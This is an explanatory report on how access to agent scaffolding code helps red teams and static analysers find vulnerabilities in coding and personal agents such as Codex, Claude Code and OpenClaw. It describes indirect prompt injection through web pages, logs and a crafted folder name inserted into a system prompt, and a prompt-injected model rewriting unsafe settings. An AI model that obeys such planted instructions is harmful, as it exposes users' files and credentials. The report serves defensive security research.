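# Using scaffolding source code to find vulnerabilities in language model agents

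## What surrounds the model in an agent, and what can each kind of tester see?

A language model agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called *scaffolding*, a harness or a runtime, supplies the model's input, processes its output, runs commands or opens web pages, and determines which actions need a person's approval. The core of this software can be very small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete central loop of a research prototype in 18 lines of code. Products can be much larger. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, which range from about 100 lines for the smallest to a combined total of roughly four million.

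A *red team* is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with its owner's consent, or under disclosure rules, to find flaws before others do. Some red teams can read an agent's scaffolding, and others have to probe the running agent from outside. Access to the code can make a flaw possible to find, easier to find or easier to confirm, or it can make no difference. The effect depends on where the flaw is in the agent, so it helps to follow one request from start to finish.

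### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this path for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose scaffolding is open source. Suppose the user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README.

Codex puts that sentence last in the prompt, after general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what its shell tool may access, any standing instructions from the user's configuration files, and the name of the current folder. A tester without the code sees none of the text before the sentence they typed, although *Just Ask* (2026) reports that outside testers can sometimes recover an agent's hidden instructions through conversation. They recover one finished prompt, whereas the code contains the rules that produce every prompt, including those a given tester will never receive. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, chooses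 among nine base prompts according to the name of the model it is using. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a section with exact word limits for replies only in Anthropic's internal builds, so nobody probing the public version would have reason to suspect it exists.

The tool list a model sees can also be incomplete. Claude Code has 43 tools, but its first prompt includes only a core set, and the model finds the others through a search tool when it needs them. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, registers 69 tools and shows the model a different selection on each platform. A tester who asks an agent what it can do may therefore get an accurate but incomplete answer. The registry in the source code lists every tool, including those that an ordinary conversation would never trigger.

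Source code can also mislead testers. In January 2026, the instructions that Codex gave each model shipped inside the program. By July, Codex was fetching them from a server, with a bundled copy as a fallback. The old instruction files were still in the repository, but no code used them, so someone who read only those files would have studied the wrong prompt.

Next the scaffolding sends the prompt to the model and waits for a reply. Reading the code doesn't help a tester predict whether the model will answer the question, refuse it or ask for a tool, because the scaffolding doesn't determine this. The only way to find out is to run the model, preferably many times. But a tester who can use the code to run a private copy can record every raw reply, while an outsider may see only what reaches the screen.

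A *parser* then checks whether the reply is a final answer or a tool request. For the README task, the first reply might be a request to read the file. Parsers also have to handle replies that are malformed or cut off. An outsider can see whether a tool ran, but not how the parser handled the reply. Pi, a deliberately small coding agent, discards all the tool requests in a reply that hit the length limit, because a half-finished request can look complete and valid. Hermes silently repairs some requests, for instance by converting a number written as text back into a number.

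A *router* matches the request to a tool and passes on the arguments, meaning the file name, search phrase or command that the model supplied. Some arguments trigger behaviour that is hard to guess. *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a flaw, since patched, in a popular open-source agent with three tools, one of which was a document search with a permission check. If the search text contained a particular marker, that tool passed part of the text to a function that executes text as program code. The user's chat message was the *source*, the place where untrusted data enters a program, and the function that executed it was the *sink*, an operation that is dangerous if such data reaches it. A tester could send that agent ordinary searches for a very long time without meeting the condition, but a tester with the source code could see it in two lines.

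Before the tool runs, a *permission check* decides whether it may. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the program rather than the model enforces the permission rules, so instructions in the prompt can affect what the model tries but not what the program allows. The program checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. If a rule denies a whole tool by name, the model never sees that tool. Anthropic's guide for developers adds an earlier stage, in which the customer's own scripts can block a call before the program checks the deny rules.

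The order in which an agent evaluates its permission rules affects what it allows. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so if a broad prohibition is followed by a narrower permission, it allows the action, whereas Claude Code blocks it. Anthropic publishes its order, so anyone can look it up. For an agent without such documentation, an outsider would have to infer the order from a long series of trials, while someone reading the source code can find it in one function.

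This step also includes default settings. By default, OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder and asks the user mainly about files outside it, stored secrets and apparent endless loops. Hermes has a hard stop for a model that keeps repeating a failed action, but it is off by default. A tester can discover some of these defaults by experimenting with a fresh installation. This is harder on a hosted service, where the public code may not show the actual settings because the company running the service may have changed them.

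Reading the source code can also reveal that a described protection is missing. According to its description, OpenCode's editing tool returns an error if the model tries to change a file it has not yet read. Barbaste and colleagues looked for the code that tracks which files the model has read and found that there is none. A tester without the source code could have discovered this by having the model edit an unread file and seeing no error, but only if they had thought to doubt the description.

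When a tool runs, many agents confine it in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and network addresses that a program can reach. Such a sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools, so a tester needs to know which ones. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools users connect from other suppliers have to supply their own guardrails. A tester can watch files change if the agent runs on their own machine, but sees only the reply if it runs remotely.

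Finally, Codex adds the README's contents to everything it has already sent and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows too long, the scaffolding replaces the history with a condensed version, so late in a session the prompt may omit or alter what the tester typed earlier.

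Attackers also use this return path to reach an agent that they cannot talk to. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is *indirect* when it arrives through content that the agent reads. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a line telling the agent to send the user's files elsewhere. The code shows whether the scaffolding marks such content as untrusted. Hermes puts labels around tool results from untrusted sources, and OpenHands, another open-source agent, does so for text from the user's repository. Reading the scaffolding won't show whether the model respects these labels.

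Agents differ in detail but run much the same cycle. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a six-phase loop common to Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and reach through messaging apps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reduces the cycle to planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the agent's state. Neither loop lists the permission check as a separate step, though placing it at the wrong point can make an agent unsafe even when each part is correct. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless add-on loaded by software that runs the add-on's setup code before the permission check. In an agent that runs on the user's own machine, every part also has the same permissions as the whole agent, so no internal barrier limits the damage from a mistake in one part.

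### Levels of access

Security testers classify their work by how much of the system they can see. In *black-box testing*, they send inputs and watch outputs without seeing the code. Its main weakness with agents is that different mechanisms can produce the same visible result. An agent may decline to delete a file because the model is cautious, a filter caught the request or a rule blocked the tool. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about input and output filters, which a black-box tester cannot study separately from the rest of the system. Which mechanism stopped the deletion matters for safety, because a rephrased request may overcome a model's caution, whereas a fixed rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

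*Grey-box testing* adds partial inside information. For agents, this is often a record of which tools the agent called, and in what order. The testing program in *VeriGrey* (2026) uses that record to guide its search for inputs that work, while the black-box program it is compared with doesn't use the record and keeps every variation it tries. Such a record helps narrow down where something happened, but is less useful for explaining why. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) gives an example from studies of agents' action logs. If agents that take fewer steps succeed more often, the scaffolding may be forcing them to stop early, searching efficiently, or working within a small step limit. The logs are consistent with all three explanations, and the source code would show which one is right.

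*White-box testing* of an agent means testing it with access to the scaffolding's source code. "White-box" also has a second meaning in AI research. Casper and colleagues use it for access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its internal activity as it runs, and the ability to train it further. They put source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

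A tester may be able to read an agent's scaffolding code but not its model's weights, or the reverse. Anyone can read the scaffolding of Codex, but the OpenAI models it normally calls are closed. A company could also wrap a freely downloadable model in secret scaffolding, which would leave the weights open and the permission checks hidden. Weights help a tester craft inputs that the model will mishandle, or look for abilities that it does not normally display, whereas scaffolding code shows what happens to the model's output afterwards. A result about one kind of white-box access is therefore weak evidence about the other. How much access auditors ought to have is a separate question.

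Labels in the research literature can differ from the ones used here. Liu and colleagues follow the custom in fuzzing research and call their tool, AgentFuzz, a "greybox" fuzzer (*fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs to trigger flaws). It counts as white-box here because it starts by extracting paths to dangerous operations from the agent's source code.

Some agents have no published source code for testers to read. Rombaut compared 13 open-source agents and left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. Barbaste and colleagues included Claude Code by working from a copy of the source that was in circulation.

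### Counting flaws

Comparing testers who have the code with those who don't means counting the flaws each group finds, and most counts start from public records. An *advisory* is a public notice of a flaw. The OpenClaw project published 602 advisories between the end of January and the middle of May 2026. A *CVE* is a flaw's number in the shared international catalogue. Liu and colleagues found 34 previously unknown flaws in agents, which had received 23 CVE numbers by the time the paper appeared. A *CWE* is an entry in a standard catalogue of types of weakness. For example, CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads a program outside the folder it should stay in.

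*Recall* is the share of real flaws that a method reports, and *precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for *static analysis*, which examines code for flaws without running it, and tested them on 217 OpenClaw advisories that they had not used in writing the rules. For 163 of these advisories, the better of their two rule sets flagged a file that the eventual fix changed, a recall of 75.1%. When they ran their rules on the current version of OpenClaw and checked 50 of the alerts by hand, 6 were real flaws, a precision of 12%.

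The two numbers should be read together, since a tool that flagged every line would have perfect recall and be useless. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program, so researchers measure recall against the flaws that people have already found and disclosed. Measured recall therefore doesn't show whether a new method can find the kinds of flaws that all earlier testers missed.

A tester who reads all the source code can still miss some flaws. Zhang and colleagues point to the incomplete denylist, a list of forbidden items that is missing an entry. The code that checks the list is correct and the list itself looks normal, so the tester has to know from another source what should be on it. Other facts exist only while the agent is running, such as whether an outsider can influence a particular web address or file path before the agent uses it.

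## Which documented flaws lie in the code and not in the model?

By count, almost all documented flaws lie in the code. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, by the part of the system at fault. Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads. This count understates the model's share because OpenClaw usually closes reports that show only that an attacker's text can influence the model. Some flaws can be exploited only when the model follows planted instructions and the code contains a mistake.

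### OpenClaw's record

OpenClaw became popular within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, before it had a mature process for handling security reports, and researchers went looking for flaws. Zhang and colleagues wanted the faulty code behind the 602 advisories that the project had published by mid-May, as test material for their audit tool, ClawAudit, so they traced each advisory to the change that fixed it and took the files as they stood just before. They couldn't recover the fix for 130 advisories, and 26 more had no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan, which left 446. (An appendix counts only 365 advisories with a link to a fix, which doesn't square with 446, so the exact totals are a little uncertain.)

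Of the 446 advisories, 12 are critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. They cover 84 types of weakness. The most common is authorization bypass, in which someone gets around a check on what they are allowed to do, with 77 advisories. Path traversal has 31, and command injection, in which untrusted text ends up inside a shell command, has 30. Another 21 have the broad label "access control". Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the program connect to an address of their choosing, has 20.

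An authorization bypass can come from an ordinary coding mistake. OpenClaw lets its owner list the people who may give the agent orders through a chat service. For one service, Nextcloud Talk, the code accepted a sender if either their permanent account ID or their display name matched the list. Users can change their display names, so anyone could pass the check by taking a listed person's name. The fix deleted the name comparison. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories with this cause across Telegram, Discord, Matrix and other services. The flaw recurred because developers wrote each connection separately and had no shared function for checking identity. In the Telegram code, matching by username was expected behavior, and an automated test confirmed that it worked. OpenClaw's documentation still offers name matching for several services, through settings whose names contain "dangerously".

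An outsider could have found this flaw by experiment, but only by thinking to vary the sender's name. In the source code, the function has a separate outcome for when the name matches.

Forged requests can make an agent expose its login credentials. OpenClaw's gateway is the central server that links the chat services, the agent and the user's machine. One function accepted any address for the gateway, so a caller could make OpenClaw connect to an outside server and present its login token. The fixed function ignores the supplied address and uses the configured one.

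### The component at fault

To decide what to look for, Zhang and colleagues started from STRIDE, a checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They diagrammed how data moves through OpenClaw and marked the main points where the program deals with something it doesn't control: user input, the tools and add-ons the agent hands work to, and the network. At each point they asked what data an attacker could control, what powerful operation came next, and which component stood between the two.

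They left out denial of service, which usually shows only in a running program, and repudiation, which concerns audit logs. They divided tampering in two, because a safeguard on text going into the prompt does nothing about a command coming out of the model. That gave five categories. (A "skill" is an add-on containing instructions and sometimes code.)

| Category | STRIDE threat | Component at fault | Typical flaw |
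|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Tampering | Prompt builder, memory writer | Outside text enters the prompt or memory as if it were a trusted instruction |
| Tool and skill execution | Tampering | Tool router, skill loader | Command injection, unsafe loading of a skill |
| Permission and isolation | Elevation of privilege | Permission check, sandbox | A tool reaches files or parts of the machine that should be off limits |
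| Network and communication | Information disclosure | Network client, logger | Forged requests, secrets in logs |
| Authentication and authorization | Spoofing | Permission check at the point of entry | A missing or avoidable check on who is calling |

An auditor classifies a borderline case by going through the categories in order and stopping at the first one whose safeguard is missing. In practice, the categories still overlap. The paper gives path traversal as an example of a tool-execution flaw in one table and lists it under permission and isolation in another.

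Suwansathit and colleagues used a different scheme, with ten parts, and published a count for each. The gateway had 121 of the 470 advisories and the connections to chat services had 119, together just over half. The filter that decides which shell commands may run had 77, the interface between the agent's decisions and its tools had 69, the container that confines those tools had 39, and the distribution of plugins and skills had 28. A red team that prompts an agent's model to misbehave would run some of this code by accident, but would have no particular reason to test how the gateway authenticates a connection.

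### Three patched flaws

Only one of the three advisories that Zhang and colleagues cite supports their claim that attackers can exploit an agent "without ever appearing in the model's prompt window", meaning the text the model receives.

One flaw in OpenClaw's code involved a folder name. According to OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, OpenClaw inserted the path of its working folder into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, without cleaning it. An attacker who could get the agent to run in a folder with a crafted name could break the prompt's structure and add instructions. The flaw has a high severity score of 8.6 out of 10, and Zhang and colleagues classify it under prompt handling. Since version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw has removed control characters and line separators from the path before using it. Someone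 reading the code that builds the prompt could see the path being inserted, but would have little reason to suspect the folder's name from chatting with the agent.

The logged-header flaw is less direct. A program that connects to the gateway sends short descriptive fields called headers, and OpenClaw copied some of these into its log unchanged if the connection closed early. The advisory, which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre republishes as CIRCL's *GHSA-G27F-9QJV-22PM* (2026), has "indirect prompt injection" in its title. The flaw is rated low severity, and according to the advisory its impact is limited unless a model or other automation later processes the log.

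Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw that the company's researchers found after asking their agent to help debug its own installation. They noticed that the logs it was using contained raw text from outside programs, and they found the cause in the source code. When they planted instructions in the logs, the agent read them, warned of a possible injection and did not comply. A black-box tester who checked only whether the attack succeeded would have recorded a pass, although the code had let a stranger's text through to the model. Since version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw has cleaned and shortened the headers it logs, which helps whichever model the user has chosen.

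Only the leaked Telegram token is a flaw in the code and not in the model. Telegram gives each bot a secret token, which is part of the web address the bot's software calls. When a call failed, the error message could include this address, and OpenClaw logged it without removing the token. Anyone who obtained the log or a crash report could impersonate the bot. OSV's *GHSA-chf7-jq6g-qrwv* (2026) describes no route from the log to the model, and the harm doesn't depend on one. OpenClaw fixed this leak in version 2026.2.15, but the code that handles failed media downloads had a similar one, which OSV's *CVE-2026-32982* (2026) lists as fixed in version 2026.3.13. A tester with the source code can search for every place where such an address reaches a log, while an outsider has to provoke each error and then obtain the log.

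The two token leaks also show how much severity scores depend on assumptions. The first scores 6.9 and the second 8.7, and the assessments differ only in whether the attacker needs local access or can attack over the network.

A narrower version of the claim by Zhang and colleagues is correct. In all three cases the mistake and the fix are in the code, and a tester who only sends the agent messages and judges its replies would probably miss the mistake.

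### When the model carries the attack

In other cases the attack has to pass through the model, but the code is still at fault. OpenClaw gives its agent a tool for changing OpenClaw's own settings, and a list specifies which settings the model must not change. Developers maintained that list by hand, and it became incomplete as the number of settings grew. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, a prompt-injected model could therefore save unsafe values for settings that affected command execution and the forwarding of credentials. Rapid7, a security company, lists the same kind of flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.20. One could blame the model for following the injected text or the code for accepting the change, but a fix in the code is more dependable because a complete guard blocks unsafe changes whatever the model requests.

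Similar cases appear in other projects, though the usual labels often don't show how the model was involved. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software. They found no type of coding weakness specific to language models. Code injection was the most common type, with 24 advisories. Command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) had 22 each. Programmers made all three mistakes long before language models existed.

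The method makes this result more likely, because advisories use weakness labels from the CWE catalogue, and a flaw that works in a new way will tend to get the nearest existing label. The advisories also have no field for whether a model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues read a random sample of 100 and labelled them with a list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. They put 44 under supply chain, 20 under excessive agency (the model had more power or freedom than it should) and 18 under prompt injection. Of the 100, 37 had more than one label.

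Ten advisories had both the prompt injection and excessive agency labels. In one of them, an attacker's text influences what the model passes to a tool, and the tool passes it on to be executed without any check. CWE labels describe the last step of such an attack, while OWASP labels describe how the attacker reached that step.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, calling a flaw "LLM-in-the-loop" only if exploiting it has to involve a language model. The study began with 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers traced each attack's path from its entry point to the dangerous operation. The resulting dataset, LiLCVE, contains the 41 flaws that qualified and another 75 that were in language-model software but could be exploited without the model. The remaining 2,772 had nothing to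 do with language models.

In 20 of the 41 flaws, the program runs code or an expression that the model generated. For example, in Langroid, a framework for building agents, an attacker could induce the model to put a malicious expression into a query plan, and Langroid then evaluated the expression as code. Seven more flaws involve database queries written by the model, and in another seven the model picks a tool or supplies its arguments. Four involve unsafe display of the model's output, and three involve mistakes in parsing the output or passing it on.

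These findings are compatible with those of Shifat and colleagues. About two thirds of the 41 flaws are familiar injection and execution weaknesses, which programmers can fix in code. But flaws that involve the model seem to be more serious and more stubborn. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of the 41 are critical. That is a higher share than among flaws that don't need the model, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper's abstract gives the gap as 15.5 percentage points and its main text gives it as 28.8.

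Twenty combinations of coding agent and model also tried to repair the flaws, and their success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for other types of flaw. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. When a program's purpose is to run what the model writes, a patch can easily make it safe by stopping it from working.

The share of flaws that involve the model depends heavily on which flaws are counted. The 41 that do are 1.4% of all the flaws that Ma and colleagues examined, but 35% of those in language-model software. They left doubtful cases out of the 41, which lowers both percentages. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, covers only agent applications. It sorts 221 real flaws into 14 types and traces them to 15 root causes in seven components, so mistakes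 in these applications aren't confined to the code that handles prompts.

### Why advisories can't give the true split

A project's own rules determine which reports become advisories. OpenClaw's documentation lists prompt injection under "Not vulnerabilities by design" unless it also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. The project usually closes such reports without action, so there would probably be no advisory if a malicious web page caused the model to send away a file using a tool it was allowed to use. OpenClaw's trust page is broader. It states that "Nothing is out of scope" and lists prompt injection among the risks, but at least one later advisory follows the narrower rule. GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026), published in July, concerns a sandboxed session that could reveal the real location of the user's folder to another session's prompt. It adds that trusted users and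 plugins remain trusted unless something crosses a separate boundary of this kind.

The advisory format also suits flaws in code better than flaws in models. An advisory lists a software package, the affected versions and, usually, the version with the fix. A model's tendency to obey planted text isn't specific to any version of OpenClaw, and the user may have chosen a model from another company.

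The counts also depend on where researchers look. In February 2026, OpenClaw's filter for shell commands had more advisories than any other part, 46 of 190. By mid-April it had 77 but ranked third, because researchers had reported many more flaws in the gateway and the chat connections. New code may explain some of this change, but a shift in researchers' attention probably explains more.

The same mistake can also lead to many advisories. The confusion between names and account IDs produced 13 because it occurred in many separate chat connections. A weakness in a model could affect every agent that uses it without adding any advisories to the total.

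Finally, these studies draw mainly on open-source software, where anyone can look for mistakes in the code. Counts for a closed agent could instead understate code flaws, because outsiders would mostly find what they could trigger through its normal inputs, and the company could fix coding mistakes without announcing them. To measure the true split between code flaws and model flaws, testers would have to spend comparable effort on the code and the model's behaviour in the same agents, and count both kinds of flaw by the same rule.

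## What does static analysis of an agent's code find and miss?

Static analysis is good at finding flaws that follow a recognizable pattern, such as a shell command built from unchecked text, and it can search thousands of projects without running them. It often misses flaws where the code does what its author intended but the intention was wrong. On a large agent, current tools raise several false alarms for each real flaw.

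### Pattern matching and taint tracking

A pattern matcher such as Semgrep turns a program into a tree, in which a function call is a branch with the function's name and arguments attached. A rule describes a small piece of a tree, with blanks for the parts that can vary. Semgrep compares the rule with every part of the program and reports each match that the rule doesn't exclude.

A typical target is OpenClaw's folder-name flaw, in which the program put the working folder's path into the system prompt without cleaning it. Zhang and colleagues' ClawAudit tool has a rule that matches text into which the program inserts a variable with a name such as "workspaceDir" or "cwd", unless the code calls a known cleaning function. Because the rule depends heavily on names, it would miss the same mistake if the variable were called "location", and it would also match a harmless error message that mentions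 the folder.

*Taint tracking* follows data from a list of sources to see whether it reaches any of a list of sinks. Within each function, the tool links every value to the values computed from it, so if the program copies part of a chat message into a file name, the file name becomes tainted too. To follow data between functions, the tool needs a *call graph*, a map of which functions can call which others. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that runs forwards from the sources and backwards from the sinks. Any function that both searches reach may lie on a dangerous path, so the tool then checks whether data actually flows from a source to a sink. A path is harmless if it passes through an effective *sanitizer*, code that cleans or rejects dangerous input.

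CodeQL, a tool from GitHub, stores facts about a program in a database. Users write queries that look for a pattern or trace a path.

### Why agents are hard to trace

Taint tracking can only follow calls that are in the call graph. Even for ordinary programs, a call graph can omit calls that happen at runtime, and *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026) presents a tool that looks for the cause of each omission. An agent's call graph often has no link between the prompt and the tools, because the model picks the tool at runtime.

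*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents. A research agent has a web search tool and can hand work over to an operations agent, which has a tool for sending email. If a user asks for recent updates and wants a colleague notified, the operations agent may send an email, but no line in the program calls the email tool. The program only lists each agent's tools and declares that a handover is possible. At run time, the model's reply names a tool, and the *framework*, a library of ready-made scaffolding, finds the matching function and runs it. A standard call graph therefore doesn't connect the user's request to the email function.

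Static analysis also can't trace data through the model, because nothing in the code specifies how the reply depends on the prompt. An analysis that assumes anyone who can influence the prompt can also influence the reply will raise false alarms, while one that assumes they can't will miss flaws that attackers reach through the model.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) separates agents whose code fixes the order of the steps from agents such as OpenClaw, whose model decides what to do next. Its tool, which helps investigators find where malicious content entered an agent, covers only the first kind, which is easier to trace. Even so, in GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research reports, ordinary taint analysis found 1,895 function calls through which such content could have entered. Using the agent's logs to rule some out still left 1,518. One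 of these calls runs "load" on an object that the program has picked from a table of file types. To learn that the call reads from the user's document collection, an analyst has to look up the table, the objects in it and the name of the surrounding function.

### LLMSmith's backward search

LLMSmith, an early tool, got useful results without taint tracking. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) used it in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* to search 11 frameworks for remote code execution vulnerabilities, which let an outsider run code of their choosing on a machine.

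LLMSmith starts from a function that executes text as code and works backwards. It finds the files that mention this function by name, builds a call graph for those files only, and notes which function makes the call. It then does the same for that caller, and so on, until it reaches a function that app developers use directly. This is much quicker than mapping a whole framework. LLMSmith found 51 of these call chains in under a minute, whereas PyCG, a general tool for building call graphs, found 13 and exceeded a one-hour limit on four of the frameworks.

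Because LLMSmith doesn't follow data, the researchers checked each chain by hand. In 44 of the 51, they could get the framework to execute arbitrary code. The other seven failed because LLMSmith had confused two functions with the same name, an attacker couldn't control what reached the dangerous function, or the framework ran the code in an isolated container. The search uncovered 20 flaws, of which 19 allowed code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. Developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 received CVE numbers.

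These flaws were fairly shallow. The average chain in each framework had between two and six functions, and the flaws usually arose because the framework ran the model's code with little or no checking. A simple search with manual review was enough to find them, but it would be harder to use on frameworks with longer chains or more elaborate checks on the model's code.

Liu, Deng and colleagues also attacked 51 web apps that might use these frameworks. They succeeded against 14 of the 24 apps with public code (58.3%) and 3 of the 27 without (11.1%). They attribute the gap to being able to read the code, but it also reflects how they chose the apps. They picked the apps with public code because that code called a vulnerable function, and found the closed-source apps by searching app markets for keywords. Nine of the closed-source apps could not execute code, compared with one of the apps with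 public code. Without those ten apps, the success rates are still 61% and 17%, but it is unclear how many of the remaining closed-source apps used a vulnerable framework.

### Supplying the missing link

Four tools from 2026 deal with the gap between prompt and tool in different ways. TaintP2X starts taint tracking from the model's reply. It uses a list of 97 functions through which Python programs commonly call a model, and a list of 236 sinks, such as functions that execute code, open files or query databases. Many programs wrap the model call in another function, so TaintP2X has a language model read the surrounding code and add these wrappers to the first list. After the taint tracking, a language model discards paths where the prompt is text that users cannot change, or where a sanitizer appears to work.

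On a test set of 35 known flaws, TaintP2X found 27 and LLMSmith found 17. AgentFuzz, which has to run the program, found 7, partly because it couldn't set up a working copy in many cases. Nearly all of TaintP2X's advantage over LLMSmith comes from the 13 flaws that involve databases, files and web requests. On the other 22, which involve executing code, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17, so the results don't show that taint tracking is much better than a backward search at finding the kind of flaw LLMSmith was made for.

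He and colleagues also ran TaintP2X on 4,772 public projects and reported 101 dangerous paths in 75 of them. They sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed 7 and fixed 5. Pruning by the language model raised precision from 36% to 68%. Taint tracking with the added wrappers produced 263 candidates, of which 95 were real, and pruning cut the list to 114, of which 78 were real. Pruning also discarded some real flaws, but it is unclear how many, because the count of real flaws fell by 17 while the paper lists only 4 as wrongly discarded. TaintP2X also has trouble following data through code that a program loads or generates while running.

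Agent Audit (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) first finds the agent's tools. Programmers usually mark a tool function with a label such as "@tool", and Agent Audit looks for 12 such patterns. Since the model supplies a tool's arguments, Agent Audit treats them as untrusted. It gives a suspicious line inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 elsewhere. But it follows data only within a single function, so if a tool passes its argument to another function that runs a dangerous command, Agent Audit can't trace the argument to that command.

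The researchers built their own test set of 22 samples with 42 flaws. Agent Audit found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep found 10, and Bandit, a security checker for Python, found 11, both without false alarms. (Bandit's published recall of 29.7% is based on 37 flaws. With all 42, it would be 26%.) Much of Agent Audit's lead comes from checks that don't trace data. Of the 42 flaws, 22 are exposed credentials or unsafe settings for connecting outside tools, and Semgrep found only one of these. Semgrep found 9 of the other 20, where Agent Audit found about twice as many, compared with four times as many overall.

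AgentFlow adds the missing connections. Wang and colleagues described 143 constructs from five popular frameworks, including the ways programs declare tools, handovers, shared memory and approval steps. AgentFlow uses these descriptions to draw a graph that connects each agent to every agent it may hand work to and to every tool on its list, because it can't predict which tool the model will pick. It reports a risk if text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can reach a sensitive tool, and the agent's text can enter that tool's arguments.

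AgentFlow flagged 238 of 5,399 Python projects. Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 of its reports and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, AgentFlow had traced the path correctly but overstated the danger, for example because the agent's tool could only read from a database. This suggests that the missing link is manageable when a program uses a known framework in a standard way.

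The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report from AgentFlow, and found 9 missed risks. The causes included custom wrappers around commands and tools that the program attaches while running. Because the sample was drawn from unreported agents, not from a list of known flaws, it doesn't show what share of flaws AgentFlow misses. If such agents greatly outnumber the reported ones, AgentFlow could miss more flaws than it finds. AgentFlow also excludes finished products such as Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes, which have their own scaffolding and don't follow a framework's conventions.

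Even a correctly traced path to a dangerous operation may be harmless. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that use the same operation to run a command. One passes the model's text to it directly, one replaces that text with a fixed command, and one checks the text against a list of allowed commands. A scanner that searches only for the operation would report all three. For each dangerous operation, Cui's scanner, AgentSecGraph, collects evidence about where its data comes from, whether something seems to guard it, and what effect it could have outside the program. A person must then decide whether there is a flaw.

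AgentSecGraph found 23,866 potentially dangerous operations in 67 projects. It found evidence that outside data could reach 41% of them, and signs of a guard for 13%. It could tie only 3% to a specific agent framework, so for most operations the evidence comes from ordinary code nearby.

Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviors by running or examining the code. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 were acceptable because of protections or limits on their use. These cases show that an outsider's text can often reach a powerful function without creating a vulnerability. They weren't a random sample, so we can't infer from them what share of dangerous-looking operations are flaws. Cui's most prominent figure, 91.1%, is the share of relevant context that the graphs preserved in nine cases, not a detection rate.

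### ClawAudit's rules for OpenClaw

ClawAudit applies pattern matching to a finished product, and its test set is several times larger than those of TaintP2X and Agent Audit. Zhang and colleagues studied the faulty code behind 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April 1, 2026, and wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries for the recurring patterns. They then collected 217 advisories published on or after that date and ran the finished rules on them once.

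Semgrep's roughly 2,815 existing rules detected 21.7% of the later advisories, and adding ClawAudit's rules raised this to 66.8%. CodeQL's 104 existing security queries detected 13.8%, and adding ClawAudit's queries raised this to 75.1%.

Many of the new rules flag risky operations that lack a necessary check. For example, a function might add outside text to a file path and never confirm that the result stays inside the permitted folder. CodeQL can detect a call to a checking function anywhere in the surrounding function, while the Semgrep rules cover only the code close to the match. This helps CodeQL most with authorization, where the check is often in a separate helper function.

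The table gives recall for some types of flaw, using the earlier and later advisories together.

| Type of flaw (number of advisories) | Semgrep alone | Semgrep with ClawAudit | CodeQL alone | CodeQL with ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a link to a forbidden file (15) | 0% | 86.7% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Change between check and use (10) | 10.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Path traversal (31) | 16.1% | 83.9% | 16.1% | 80.6% |
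| Authorization bypass (77) | 23.4% | 58.4% | 9.1% | 80.5% |
| Access through someone else's resource ID (10) | 40.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
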